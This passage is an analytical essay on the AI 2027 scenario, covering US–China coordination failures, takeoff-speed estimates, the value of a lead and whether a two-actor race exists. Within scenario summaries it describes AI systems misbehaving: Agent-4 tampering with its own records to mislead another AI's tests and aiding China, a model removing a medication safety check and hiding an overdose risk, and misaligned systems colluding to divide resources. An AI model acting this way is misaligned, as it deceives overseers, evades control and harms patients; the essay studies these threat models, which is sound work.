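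The premise that no agreement is possible can also mean different things. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, even if it knows the other has stopped. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers mutual restraint and races only because it expects the other to. They think informed, rational states would be in a trust dilemma, since a superintelligence that escaped control would threaten the state that built it. If so, verification could be enough to stop the race.

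The kind of dilemma a government faces depends on how dangerous it thinks its own system is. Suppose a government values winning with a safe system at 100, a joint pause at 80 and losing control at 0. Even if it could race unopposed, it would prefer the joint pause if it put the chance of losing control above 20%. China's General Secretary seems to be above that threshold in November 2027, since he is frightened of misalignment and is also losing. The American President seems to be below it. He turns down unprecedented concessions because he thinks he is winning, and better inspections would not have changed his mind. His refusal is still part of a coordination failure, because both countries end up worse off than they would under a pause, but it comes more from misjudging the danger than from distrusting China.

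### Three failures to coordinate

People in *AI 2027* fail to act together in at least three relationships, and each would need a different remedy.

The United States and China fail to agree on a slowdown because China wants one and the United States prefers to extend its lead. A treaty that each side could verify would remedy this.

OpenBrain and the American government also fail to act together, largely because the company controls what officials know. In August 2027 the President wonders how alignment works and whether the AIs are on his side. OpenBrain assures him that its systems have passed extensive tests and are fully obedient, although its safety team could not establish whether Agent-3 was honest. The company keeps the White House informed mainly because only the executive branch could realistically stop it. The British government learns even less. OpenBrain had agreed to share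 models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it counts only external release as deployment, so the institute does not see the models OpenBrain uses internally. Stricter disclosure rules could help, and China would not have to agree to them.

Inside OpenBrain, the safety staff have evidence that supports a pause, but only the executives can order one. The executives could take the staff's advice without a treaty or inspectors. Their failure to pause fits the definition of a coordination failure, since everyone at the company would have been better off with a pause, but most people would call it a bad decision. One remedy would be to let the safety staff suspend a system themselves.

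If OpenBrain had no rivals, the coordination failure between the governments would disappear, because there would be no other project to restrain. The company would still have a reason to reassure the President, who could shut it down. But it would have fewer excuses for secrecy, and it might have kept the safety-minded employees it lost when the government tightened security against Chinese spies.

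The disagreement inside the company would probably survive in a milder form. In January 2027, only ten of the 200 OpenBrain researchers with access to its most advanced work are on the alignment team. A company with no competitors might still want superintelligence quickly, for the money or the cures it could bring. The AI Futures Project says OpenBrain's employees fail to align their systems because they cannot judge well enough whether an attempt has worked, and because the people in charge are too unwilling to give up performance for safety. Removing every rival would probably make the leaders more willing to accept a weaker system. It would not directly help anyone judge whether a system was aligned, but it would give the researchers more time to find out.

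### Changing one thing at a time

If coordination failure caused the catastrophe, coordination would have prevented it. One way to test this is to change only one condition at the time of the committee's October 2027 vote and ask whether the outcome would be different. The answers involve some guesswork, because the two published endings vary only the vote.

If DeepCent did not exist, OpenBrain would still have American competitors three to nine months behind it that wanted to catch up. But a single government has authority over all of them, so it could order every company to stop and check that they had. The trailing companies even push for regulation to slow OpenBrain in July 2027, though the President sides with OpenBrain. Without DeepCent, opponents of a pause would lose their argument about China, which might be enough to reverse the committee's close vote to continue. If so, the rivalry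 between the countries was a cause of the catastrophe. If the committee still voted to continue, the problem would lie with OpenBrain and Washington, and a treaty with China might have done little good.

The vote in *AI 2027* is also close enough that two committee members can decide between extinction and survival, whereas Critch's network of automated companies grows no matter who takes part. Competition from DeepCent makes a reckless choice more likely but does not force it. The slowdown ending partly fits Critch's pattern, though, because DeepCent takes the kind of risk that OpenBrain has just avoided, under the same competitive pressure.

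With a two-year lead for OpenBrain, DeepCent would still be a rival but a much less urgent threat. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain needs about three months to get from the vote to a model that is both readable and aligned. That is longer than its actual two-month lead but only an eighth of a two-year lead, so OpenBrain could stop, do the work and still be well ahead without asking China for anything. If the committee would stop under those conditions, then the short lead was a cause of the catastrophe, and a longer lead could have prevented it without an agreement. This is roughly what Aschenbrenner recommends. If the committee would race anyway, fear of being overtaken was never its main reason. There is slight evidence for this in the race ending, where a slightly longer lead does not make OpenBrain's leaders any more willing to stop, but that lead is only one month longer, so we can't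 infer much about what they would do with a comfortable one.

A long lead might also provoke an attack. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state with no hope of winning might strike its rival's datacentres or chip factories before the rival can finish. In their view, a country can race without a serious risk of war only if its adversaries do not understand what is at stake, do not know about the project, or think they can still win. The third condition requires a close race. So a two-year American lead might give OpenBrain time to be careful but also give China a reason to strike. A war that left both countries worse off than a deal would also be a coordination failure, though one that had little to do with OpenBrain's safety research.

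Conclusive evidence against Agent-4 would probably have changed the vote. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's leaders shut Agent-4 down when they get proof. The AI Futures Project adds that this was far more proof than most people would have needed, which suggests that the leaders were hard to persuade. If proof in October would have stopped them, then doubt caused the catastrophe as much as the rivalry did. The catastrophe needed both, since the leaders might have paused on the existing evidence if they had faced no rival, or paused despite a close rival if they had had proof.

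Even proof that Agent-4 is misaligned might delay the race only briefly. It would give OpenBrain a reason to stop using Agent-4, but the company could still build a replacement as fast as it can. The AI Futures Project notes that getting caught might not set a scheming AI back very much in a race, because developers might retrain it with hasty methods that do not work. China would not automatically be persuaded either, since it would need its own evidence about its own system. Proof that only OpenBrain has seen might therefore settle the argument inside the company without bringing the two governments much closer to agreement.

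The remaining change is to make alignment too hard to solve in the time available, which depends on whether the leader acts alone or with its rival. If alignment takes less time than the lead, the leader can do the work alone, and failing to do so is its own mistake. If alignment takes longer than the lead but less time than a joint pause could last, coordination matters most, because an agreement can provide time that the leader doesn't have. With a two-month lead and a problem that takes three months, OpenBrain is only just in this position. In the slowdown ending, it gets by without an agreement because the government gives OpenBrain its American competitors' compute and cyberattacks slow DeepCent by about a quarter, but these measures would hardly have been enough if alignment had taken five years.

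If alignment takes longer than any pause could last, a temporary slowdown only postpones the catastrophe. The warning signs could prevent it only by persuading people to give up on superintelligence, since no amount of extra testing would make it safe. Both countries would still be better off if neither built it, so racing ahead would be a coordination failure. But the agreement they needed would be much harder to keep than the pause China asks for in *AI 2027*, because it would have to last until someone solved alignment, and nobody could say when that would be.

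## How fast AI research would speed up and what a lead of months can buy

The value of a two-month lead depends on how fast the companies are working. In AI 2027, OpenBrain makes about three months of ordinary algorithmic progress in two calendar months in early 2026. By September 2027, it makes more than eight years' worth in the same amount of time. The premise that automated research shortens takeoff to months, while the leader stays only a few months ahead, requires a speedup of roughly this size, which nobody has ever observed.

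### The speedup in the story

In *AI 2027* the AI research progress multiplier, which covers only better algorithms, rises as follows. The last column is simple multiplication.

| Date in the story | What has changed at OpenBrain | Multiplier | Ordinary algorithmic progress in two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 assists the researchers | 1.5 | 3 months |
| January 2027 | Each researcher manages a team of Agent-2 copies | 3 | 6 months |
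| March 2027 | Agent-3 takes over the coding | 4 | 8 months |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 does most of the research | 10 | 20 months |
| August 2027 | AI matches the best human researchers | 25 | 50 months |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 surpasses them | 50 | 100 months |

The early speedups in AI 2027 are surprisingly small for the amount of labour involved. In March, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times their normal speed, but research goes only four times faster because somebody still has to choose the experiments, the experiments take time to run, and each extra coder helps less than the one before. In June, the company spends 6% of its compute on running Agent-3 and 25% on experiments. Its human researchers no longer write code, but research would slow by half without their ideas. In September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 each think about 50 times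 faster than a person, but research goes only about 50 times faster because they have too few chips to test their ideas on.

AI 2027 already includes a severe shortage of compute for experiments, so critics who raise this bottleneck mostly disagree with the AI Futures Project about how severe it is.

### Dividing human time by the speedup

To estimate how long takeoff would last, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, split it into steps between four milestones. For each step they guessed how long human researchers would need with no help from AI and no increase in training compute. They then guessed how much faster the work would go with AI and divided the human time by the speedup. These are their median estimates, on the assumption that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027:

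| Milestone | What the system can do | Multiplier | Time to the next milestone, humans only | Time to the next milestone, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best coder's job in AI research, much faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | 5 | 4 years (15% chance of none) | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same, for the whole job of the best AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | 0.3 years |
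| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than any human | 250 | 95 years | 0.16 years |
| Superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than any human | 2,000 | | |

The division has to use an average multiplier, because the multiplier keeps rising during each step. Between the superhuman and the superintelligent researcher, it rises from 25 to 250. If it rises at a steady percentage rate as the work proceeds, its effective average is about 64, and 19 years divided by 64 is 3.6 months, which agrees with the simulation's result of 0.3 years.

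The 19 years come from an assumption about diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that every doubling of total research improves the AI's research ability by a fixed factor. They assume that humans alone would need about ten years of research to automate a middling OpenBrain researcher and five more to match the best one, so total research grows by half, from 10 years to 15. They define the next jump as twice as large, so total research grows by half and then by half again, from 15 years to almost 34, an increase of about 19. If the first jump took ten years instead of five, the same formula would give 60 years for the next jump, which would last about 11 months at the same multipliers.

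The estimated time to get from coder to researcher depends on what the coder lacks. It might lack nothing, or it might need new training tasks, which people could build in about two years. If those tasks needed far more compute, or if the missing skill required a scientific advance such as learning from less data, the guess is about five years.

The multipliers are also rough. For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland listed the ways nearly free coding would help. For example, a company could devote all its chips to its most promising project, or catch bugs before they ruined an experiment. Multiplying their guesses for each gave 5.8, which they rounded down to 5. The same method gave 417 for the superhuman researcher. They wrote that this "feels too high" and used two survey-based estimates instead, 26 and 24.

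That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both estimates include the same factor of 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best. Kokotajlo and Lifland derived that factor from a survey of eight friends at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Another input came from a Slack poll of six AI safety researchers. They call the surveys informal and say the forecast relies substantially on intuition, because there is too little evidence to do anything else.

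Kokotajlo and Lifland give a median date of April 2028 for superintelligence, four months later than in the AI 2027 scenario, but their 80% range runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100. Three professional forecasters from FutureSearch gave a median of one year for the step from superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher, about three times as long as Kokotajlo and Lifland's median.

### How far apart two months puts the companies

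Suppose that in August 2027 DeepCent stands where OpenBrain stood two months earlier, and that OpenBrain's multiplier has averaged 17 since then, about halfway between June's 10 and August's 25. OpenBrain has then gained 34 months of human-pace progress. DeepCent works at a multiplier of 10, so it needs 3.4 months to cover the same ground. (This is arithmetic on the scenario's numbers, and the AI Futures Project does not publish the result.)

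DeepCent is "two months behind" in the sense that it is where OpenBrain was two months ago, but it will need 3.4 months to get to where OpenBrain is now. If OpenBrain keeps working at a multiplier of 25, it will have made another 85 months of human-pace progress by then. For scale, 34 months separate the launch of ChatGPT from September 2025, though better algorithms explain only part of what changed in that time.

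DeepCent might need even longer, because it has half as many chips and Kokotajlo and Lifland define every company's multiplier using OpenBrain's resources.

The sum also overstates the gap in some ways. DeepCent doesn't have to repeat OpenBrain's failed experiments if it knows which ones worked. In the story, many of OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation, so a good enough spy could save DeepCent months of work. One spy tells Beijing about the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4 before the White House catches him.

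Algorithms may also reach a limit beyond which they can't be improved. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a model whose training cost has halved every year. If AI made research 100 times faster, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five or ten times before it reached a limit. A leader that reaches such a limit can't improve its algorithms further while its rival catches up.

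How much this helps DeepCent depends on how far away the limit is. If ten years of human-pace progress remain above OpenBrain's August level and both multipliers stay where they are, OpenBrain would reach the limit in just under five months. DeepCent would have to cover the same ten years plus the 34 months it is behind, which would take a little over 15 months. The limit would eventually eliminate OpenBrain's lead in algorithms, but for about ten months only OpenBrain would have the best possible algorithms, and that can be long enough to decide a race.

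Once the two companies have similar algorithms, the number of chips matters more. Giving OpenBrain the trailing American companies' datacentres would raise its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%, against DeepCent's 10%. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a leading company cut to a tenth of its compute would still do research at 40% of its former speed. If the same relationship held for adding chips, having 2.5 times as many would make OpenBrain's research about 1.4 times faster. The researchers they polled on Twitter expected extra compute to help slightly less. Anything proportional to the number of chips, such as how many copies of a model the company can run, would increase by the full 2.5 times.

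### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner argues that a long lead gives a country time to work on safety. A country two years ahead can spend some of that time on alignment during the most dangerous part of takeoff and still finish first, but one only two months ahead has no time to spare. On this view, someone who worries about misalignment should want the United States to get as far ahead as it can.

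A country usually extends its lead by going faster, which also brings dangerous systems sooner. Suppose the leader would automate its research in 24 months and its rival in 26. With an all-out effort, the leader gets there in 18 months, and its lead grows from two months to eight. If it then pauses for all eight months to work on safety, it resumes in month 26, when the rival catches up. It gets six more months to study a real system than it would have had without the speedup, and these are probably more useful than six months spent preparing for one. If it doesn't pause, the speedup has only taken away six months of preparation.

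So this kind of lead makes people safer only if the leader is willing to use it up and the rival keeps to its old schedule. If the rival responds with an all-out effort of its own and arrives in month 20, the lead is back to two months and both countries have six months less than they started with. In *AI 2027*, China reacts in roughly this way, since the American lead helps persuade it to build a national project.

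A leader can also lengthen its lead by slowing the rival instead of speeding up its own research. Better security and export controls do this without bringing the leader's own dangerous systems any closer. But they don't stop the rival from using models that other companies release openly. Aschenbrenner expected open-source models to fall behind as the frontier advanced, and *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) marks this as the clearest miss among his major predictions. If strong models remain free to download, a rival can start close behind the leader, however well the leader guards its own weights.

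How much safety research OpenBrain could do with its lead also depends on who does the work. If it could trust Agent-4 with alignment, and alignment research sped up as much as research on algorithms, a one-month pause might yield four years of ordinary progress. If it could trust only its human staff, the same pause would yield one month of progress.

### Objections to the speed

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2025), criticizes the forecast of when the superhuman coder would arrive. That forecast extends a trend in the "time horizon" of AI systems, which is the length of coding task they can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take. According to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that. In its forecast, the AI Futures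 Project gave substantial weight to the possibility that each doubling would be quicker than the last.

If the first doubling of the horizon takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whether the AI starts with tasks that take an hour or tasks that take a second. The date therefore depends much more on the assumed shape of the curve than on what present systems can do.

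*The practical value of flawed models*, a largely sympathetic response to titotal, also treats the accelerating curve as the main weakness. Its author had already set the probability of accelerating growth to about zero when experimenting with the code. *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* is more favourable to the forecast and argues that titotal sometimes demands a closer fit to past data than the forecast needs. Lifland updated the model in response to criticism, but titotal thought most of the objections still stood.

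The forecasters have since moved their dates considerably later. A May 2025 note in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* lengthened the timelines slightly, and a July update moved the median a year and a half later. The AI Futures Project's replacement model, *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding is fully automated.

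Much of this concerns when takeoff begins, which has little effect on the two-actor argument. If takeoff began in 2030 and a rival was two months behind, the leader would face the same choice. But the December revision also lowered the early speedups, which do matter to the argument because they help determine how far the leader pulls ahead before anyone outside notices.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against the idea of a sudden takeoff. They say AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions need time to turn new methods into useful products and to adopt them. *AI 2027* avoids much of this delay because its crucial events happen inside one company, which can use a new model the day it finishes training. The objection is stronger against what happens afterwards, because even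 if OpenBrain's algorithms were years ahead, the armed forces would have to test and adopt the new systems before the lead was worth much against China.

Another objection is based on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If AI cannot speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time, it cannot make their existing work go more than ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI could also change which work gets done. A system that was very bad at running experiments but excellent at choosing them could more than double the pace of research without reducing the time researchers spend running experiments.

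This makes the choice of experiments, or "research taste", the main point of disagreement. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* considers what a 2,500-fold speedup would take when datacentres can run only a limited number of experiments. AI might choose experiments ten times better and learn five times more from each one, but savings elsewhere would still have to supply the remaining factor of 50. Kokotajlo and Lifland think there is enough room for improvement. The eight researchers they surveyed estimated that a company staffed entirely with its best people would make progress about six times faster than one staffed with its middling people, and that better choice of experiments alone would make it about three times faster. Since ability does not seem to level off among the best humans, Kokotajlo and Lifland infer that AI could be much better still.

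There is now a little direct evidence about research taste. According to the AI Futures Project, preliminary results from P-Zero Research suggest that Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, matches human experts at judging research on tasks with checkable answers, earlier than the forecasters had expected. Real research questions often have no checkable answer, so the result is weaker evidence of whether a model could set the direction of a whole project.

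Economists frame the same disagreement as one about the value of *r*, the number of times AI's research ability doubles each time total research doubles. Progress driven by software alone speeds up if *r* is above 1 and gradually dies out if it is below 1. Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates imply an *r* of about 4. Tom Davidson, who built a similar model earlier, estimated it at 2 in 2022 and later at 1.2. Erdil and Barnett, writing for the research group Epoch AI, think *r* is near or below 1 after accounting for the need for experiments and data, and that software alone would improve efficiency less than tenfold.

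Part of the difference is about what to measure. Davidson mainly looks at how much less compute new algorithms need to match an old model. Kokotajlo and Lifland prefer to measure how much more compute the old algorithms would need to match a new model, a figure that could be vastly larger. They give the example of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who could study for billions of years without ever playing as well as the best computer. This is a fair reason to think that efficiency figures understate progress, but it doesn't show whether the right number is 1.5 or 4.

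### What the evidence shows so far

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, but the speedup of AI research was well behind, mostly because the forecasters had overestimated how much AI was helping at the start. They thought the speedup at the end of 2025 had only reached the level they had originally assumed for the beginning of the story. They had also expected the leading American company to be three to nine months ahead of the others, but the gap looked more like zero to two months.

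If progress stayed at 65%, the stretch from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. With slower growth in compute and staff, it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. A takeoff of almost two years is not fast in the usual sense. A two-month lead would give a smaller advantage at any given moment because the multiplier would rise more slowly, but there would be more time for warning signs to appear.

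In 2026 the forecasts moved back towards earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A further update, after the publication of *AI 2040*, raised the estimated pace of progress to 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. It also lowered the estimated probability of very fast takeoffs, because the model now includes the time a company needs to train a new system before it can benefit from better algorithms. These forecasts assume that development goes as fast as the technology allows, so they leave out any slowdown governments might impose.

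The update's preferred method extrapolates "coding uplift", which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. Anthropic's surveys of its staff suggested an uplift of 1.25 for a model from September 2025 and 4 for one in use by April 2026. Kokotajlo thinks employees probably exaggerate and puts the present figure at 2. He expects the gain (the uplift minus 1) to double every five months, and guesses that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

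The starting figure is uncertain, though. A METR study measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thinks is too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The same calculation starting from 1.04 gives almost four years. Programmers' speed is also only one part of the research multiplier. If staff write code four times faster but still wait as long for a free chip, research speeds up much less than fourfold.

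Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI does more research, and more research produces better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this feedback loop is strong enough to keep accelerating progress without more people or chips. For each stage, the paper considers the percentage gain that results from a 1% gain at the previous stage, then multiplies these figures. If the product is above 1, progress keeps accelerating by itself. For example, if a 1% improvement in algorithms made AI capable enough to raise total research effort by 0.8%, and 1% more research effort eventually improved algorithms by 1.5%, the product would be 1.2 and progress would keep accelerating.

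Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research would become explosive only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, raised research productivity by at least 15%. Since the launch of coding agents, the increase has been about 9% per point. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and find signs that the return has been rising, so they do not rule out crossing the threshold soon. Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast holds training compute fixed, so it depends on the loop passing this threshold. They expect that to happen once AI can do nearly all the coding, so a figure of 9% in 2026 is evidence against an explosion now but only weak evidence against one later.

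The loop could also pass the threshold, produce a burst of rapid progress, and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst a growth spurt. It could happen because AI will probably be better at improving some parts of model training than others. If two parts each account for half the cost and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper, the total cost only falls by about half. In a race, the leader could progress rapidly for a few months and then stall for long enough that the rival catches up.

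Uneven progress could also limit what the lead is good for. AI might get rapidly better at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the results, without improving nearly as fast at tasks that matter to the wider economy. A company with such AI could have extraordinary research capacity but little power over anyone else. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect most of this research skill to carry over to other fields, which is why they allow so little time between a superintelligent researcher and general superintelligence.

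Outsiders may find it hard to tell when the threshold has passed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder, using a "reproduction number" like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. In this model, a company's research can start to amplify itself before anyone sees it accelerate, and progress can also be rapid without any self-amplification. A government that waited for visible acceleration before negotiating with its rival could therefore start too late. Governments could also mistake rapid progress for self-amplification and join a race that had not begun.

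## Whether there is a race between two actors

The two-actor argument holds only if a rival could overtake the leader during a pause. In *AI 2027*, only DeepCent could do this, because OpenBrain's American competitors are further behind and, in the slowdown ending, the government merges the strongest of them into OpenBrain. In reality, each leading American company's closest competitors in 2026 were other American companies, and researchers disagreed about whether China was trying to build superintelligence.

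### A crowded frontier

In reality, the lead in AI has changed too often to match a scenario with one clear American leader. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, Google DeepMind took the record from OpenAI with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI took it back with o3 sixteen days later. o3 scored about 2.4 points higher, which is roughly two months of progress, since the record rises by about 14 points a year. The margins of error overlap, so Gemini may have been just as good. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson wrote in May 2026 that the companies were still changing places on the leaderboards every month.

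These comparisons cover only released models. A company's internal models could be well ahead of its public ones, as OpenBrain's are in AI 2027, and outsiders would not see this in the scores.

Epoch AI estimates that China has lagged the United States by about seven months on average since 2023. For a leading American company, a domestic rival one month behind is a greater worry. If the company paused for three months and nobody else did, the domestic rival would overtake it, but it would still be four months ahead of China. The American government could prevent this loss of position by making every American company pause together. In 2026, then, any one company had several close competitors, but for Washington the race was nearly unipolar, with China as the only foreign competitor that mattered.

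### What two more American companies would change

The AI Futures Project's follow-up scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, has more competitors. OpenBrain is only one month ahead of two American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs. DeepCent is more than six months behind until it steals one of OpenBrain's models.

The American companies compete for customers and investors as well as for better research. Some executives want to fix the models' faults before releasing them and keep scarce computing power for research. Other executives argue that the companies cannot pay for more datacentres without revenue, and they win the argument. The companies therefore release powerful models earlier than they otherwise would, and the public finds out what the models can do.

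Unemployment rises sharply. Then a hospital network asks NeuroMorph's model to update the software that dispenses medicine, and the model removes a safety check to make the software faster. Four patients die. NeuroMorph's researchers discover that the model knew about the risk of an overdose and did not tell the engineers. The company withdraws the model and raises the share of its compute that goes to safety from 4% to 9%, compared with 3% at OpenBrain. Congress requires the companies to give their best models to the Department of Energy for testing and provides $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI.

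Officials are already worried when the memo about Agent-4 leaks, and they have a second advanced AI, Elara-3, built by a different company, Elaris. The President orders the two models to test each other. In a week the models run hundreds of tests that would have taken people months to design. Elara-3 becomes increasingly confident that Agent-4 is working against its developers. But Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and points out anything suspicious Elara-3 has done, so the human experts cannot be sure which to believe. They judge Agent-4 more likely than not to be misaligned, and the White House shuts it down for that reason, although officials know they may lose the race to China. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, six of the ten committee members refuse to act on similarly uncertain evidence.

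The shutdown comes too late to contain Agent-4, which has already helped China get a copy. Other copies spread to governments that fear American dominance. Agent-4 and DeepCent's model gain influence over enough weapons to threaten a war, though they estimate only a 10% chance of taking over the world. In December 2027 they make a deal with Elara-3 in which the two misaligned systems get three quarters of the resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Governments sign a treaty whose first step is to switch off about 90% of the world's AI compute.

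People do much better here than in the race ending, but the extra companies are only part of the reason. The scenario also makes alignment slightly easier and the American government somewhat more competent. Its author gave little weight to the added pressure of a closer race, because OpenBrain already spends so little on alignment in *AI 2027* that competition could hardly reduce it further. The scenario therefore leaves out much of the harm that a crowded race might do to a more careful company's alignment work. The author also thought the final deal could plausibly have collapsed into a world war, and chose the version where it holds largely because it was easier to model. Kokotajlo found the sequence of events a bit too fast and too optimistic, although he said similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises.

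Still, the scenario gives two plausible reasons why more companies might help. Competition to sell AI shows the public and the government what it can do, and a competitor's model can help check one that seems suspicious. Different companies may also make different technical choices. Elaris at first avoids the unreadable form of reasoning that OpenBrain adopts, because that form makes misbehaviour harder to catch. This slows Elaris down and it falls behind, but it ends up with the model that the government trusts.

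### Whether a second AI could protect people

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks *AI 2027* underestimates what everyone other than the leader could do. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) says that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers in the story while other people's defences barely improve. The scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and he argues that if medicine improves that much, protection against an engineered disease should improve too.

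He estimates that better air filtering could reduce the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, rapid testing by a factor of 3 and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together these would reduce it 18-fold, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. He also expects AI to help software developers find the flaws in their code before releasing it. Someone facing a very persuasive AI could use another AI, only slightly less capable, to point out the manipulation.

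Buterin does not expect people to win such a conflict cleanly, but he thinks a high chance that an attack would partly fail could deter an AI that already had a comfortable position. The defences would have to be under local control, and the leading AI must not be able to disable them all at once or persuade people that they are unnecessary. Buterin therefore worries about the plan to build one dominant, aligned American AI, because nobody else could resist it if the alignment failed. He favours slowing down, but he also wants advanced technology to spread widely enough that no one gets very far ahead.

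In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) replies that nobody in the race ending learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so there is no loyal AI to defend people. He accepts that a friendly superintelligence could build the countermeasures quickly enough. But he expects power to be too concentrated by then, and he fears that a friendly AI six months behind a hostile one would lose. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier throughout takeoff. At least one of them would also need an aligned AI, and he expects aligning it to set a company back by more than three months.

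Tom Davidson, whose estimates of research speedups are lower than Kokotajlo's, thought a six-month delay would matter less. In his view, an AI takeover would depend on physical infrastructure that takes years to build, so people would have longer to respond. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, pointed out that several misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate against humanity, as they do in *AI 2027*.

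The AI Futures Project estimated that American companies were zero to two months apart at the end of 2025. A gap that small would satisfy Kokotajlo's first condition if it lasted through takeoff. His second condition is harder to assess, because it depends on whether the companies would fail at alignment for the same reasons. Suppose each of three companies has a 20% chance of aligning its AI. If their chances are independent, there is a 49% chance that at least one succeeds. If they all use the same methods and succeed or fail together, the chance is still 20%. If competition halves each company's chance, these figures fall to 27% and 10%. Extra companies therefore make people safer only if they differ enough from one another to make up for the haste they cause.

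### What China is trying to do

In *AI 2027* the Chinese government nationalises AI research, steals an American model and later asks for a pause. The real government had not visibly begun to do these things by late 2026. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society, Graylin says that Chinese AI companies compete much more with each other than with the United States. They disagree about whether to give their models away. He says that neither government knew much about what the Chinese company DeepSeek had achieved before it became famous in January 2025, which would be odd if DeepSeek were part of a closely managed national project.

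Graylin, who has spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, thinks American companies are pursuing superintelligence while China is mainly trying to use AI throughout its economy. China accounts for 54% of the world's new industrial robots, for example, and more than 100 million people use ByteDance's Doubao chatbot every day.

China's policy on chips is some of the best evidence for this view. The United States has loosened its export controls several times and now allows Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. But Chinese companies need their government's approval to buy them, and Graylin cites remarks by the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggesting that China had not bought any. A government that expected superintelligence within two years would probably want every good chip it could get. China seems willing to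 slow its own AI companies now to build up a domestic chip industry, which makes more sense if it expects the competition to last for decades.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". It points out that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race are missing, and that China does not seem, at least in public, to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. It quotes the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

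Much of the lobbying based on this story comes from technology companies, which benefit if fear of China discourages regulation. Rendall and colleagues compare them to earlier groups that had privileged information and exaggerated foreign threats for their own benefit. This is a good reason to distrust what the companies say about China, but they could still be right, and a secret Chinese project would not show up in public statements.

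*AI 2027* got a mixed reception in China. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, which mainly covers media reports published between 4 and 7 April 2025, found that many left out DeepCent and the race with the United States. Their writers may have thought the race uninteresting or too politically sensitive to discuss.

Other sceptics doubt that there is anything to win. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI has no finish line because knowledge spreads too easily. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released o1 in September 2024, but the release showed competitors that training models to reason at length worked. Four months later DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen quotes the writer Dan Wang, who expects Chinese companies to follow closely if an American one reaches superintelligence.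 Wang thinks the United States would then lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb, unless superintelligence immediately gave it a decisive advantage.

Wang's exception is roughly what *AI 2027* predicts. If AI makes several years of ordinary progress in four months, a rival that catches up in four months may be too late. Arbel and Tokson recognise that self-improving AI could give the leader a lasting advantage, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent it. Their argument that the race cannot be won is therefore strong if takeoff is slow but much weaker if it is fast.

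The easy spread of ideas also supports part of the two-actor argument, because it lets a rival stay close without enormous effort, and perhaps without wanting superintelligence. If American companies paused, a Chinese company that only wanted to sell better chatbots and coding tools could eventually overtake them.

### Signs that China is competing for the lead

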